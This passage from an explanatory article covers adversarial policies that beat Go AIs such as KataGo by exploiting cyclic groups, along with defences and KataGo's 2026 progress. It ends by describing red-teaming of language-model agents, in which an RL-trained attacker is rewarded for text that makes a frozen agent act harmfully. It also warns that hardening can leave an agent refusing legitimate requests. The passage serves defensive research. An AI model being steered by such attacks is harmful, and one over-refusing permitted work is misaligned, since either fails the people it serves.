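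Training the adversary took 467% of the compute used to train this victim, because the victim had trained for far less time than KataGo. Most of the adversary's compute went into the original version, and adapting it to the transformer took about 73% of the victim's compute. The attack therefore needed much more compute relative to its victim than the attacks on KataGo did, but it still shows that a transformer can have the same weakness.

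Self-play is the most likely remaining explanation, because a program that only meets opponents that share its strengths and blind spots may never have to learn what happens to large rings. In a comment on *Beyond the board*, KataGo's developer notes that the attack on the transformer and the separately trained attack on the nine-round victim are both still cyclic.

The variations look much alike to a person, and the defence is simply to capture the adversary's stones inside the ring before the adversary closes in from outside. The victims, however, seem to learn each variation separately. Wang and colleagues compared the network's activations on two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a complete ring and one without, and found the clearest differences in a few parts of one layer. Training on cyclic positions changed those parts in much the same way as breaking the ring did,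 so it may have altered the network's response to familiar rings without teaching it a general rule.

More search does not make up for the attacker's ability to train again. Tseng and colleagues measured how much extra search a victim needs to beat a copy of itself with a fixed search budget. Victims needed even more search to beat the strongest adversaries, although those adversaries play Go badly.

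Tseng and colleagues suggest faster ways of finding varied attacks, population methods such as PSRO, and victims that keep learning while an attacker probes them. PSRO's poor results in Atari games are a reason for caution about population methods. Continued learning would remove the fixed target that makes the attacker's problem easy, but it could also let the attacker steer the victim.

### KataGo in 2026

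KataGo has become stronger since these tests. By July 2026, volunteers had contributed more than 95 million training games to its public training run. Its strongest network belonged to a large new series that a contributor called hzy and the company ZhiziGo introduced in April. KataGo also adopted a transformer design in 2026. The Go analysis service AI Sensei reports in *Transformers are here* that the new network misreads complicated fights less often at essentially the same speed.

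It is unclear whether the 2026 networks are also harder to exploit. The training run's ratings come from games between its networks, and ordinary games of this kind had not revealed the cyclic weakness. The 2024 transformer result is of little help, because that program was much weaker than KataGo. Training a new adversary against one of the current networks would test this directly.

### Hardening language-model agents

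Developers can apply the same cycle of attack and defence to agents built on language models, which may read web pages or messages written by strangers. A developer can freeze the agent and use reinforcement learning to train a second model, rewarding it whenever its text makes the agent do something harmful. The agent then trains on the successful attacks, and the cycle repeats. As in Go, resisting those attacks is easier than resisting a newly trained attacker, so the agent should be tested against both. It should also be tested on ordinary tasks, in case it has become safer only by refusing legitimate requests. Tseng and colleagues expect robustness to be harder to achieve in open-ended settings than in Go, where the rules allow only a limited set of moves.
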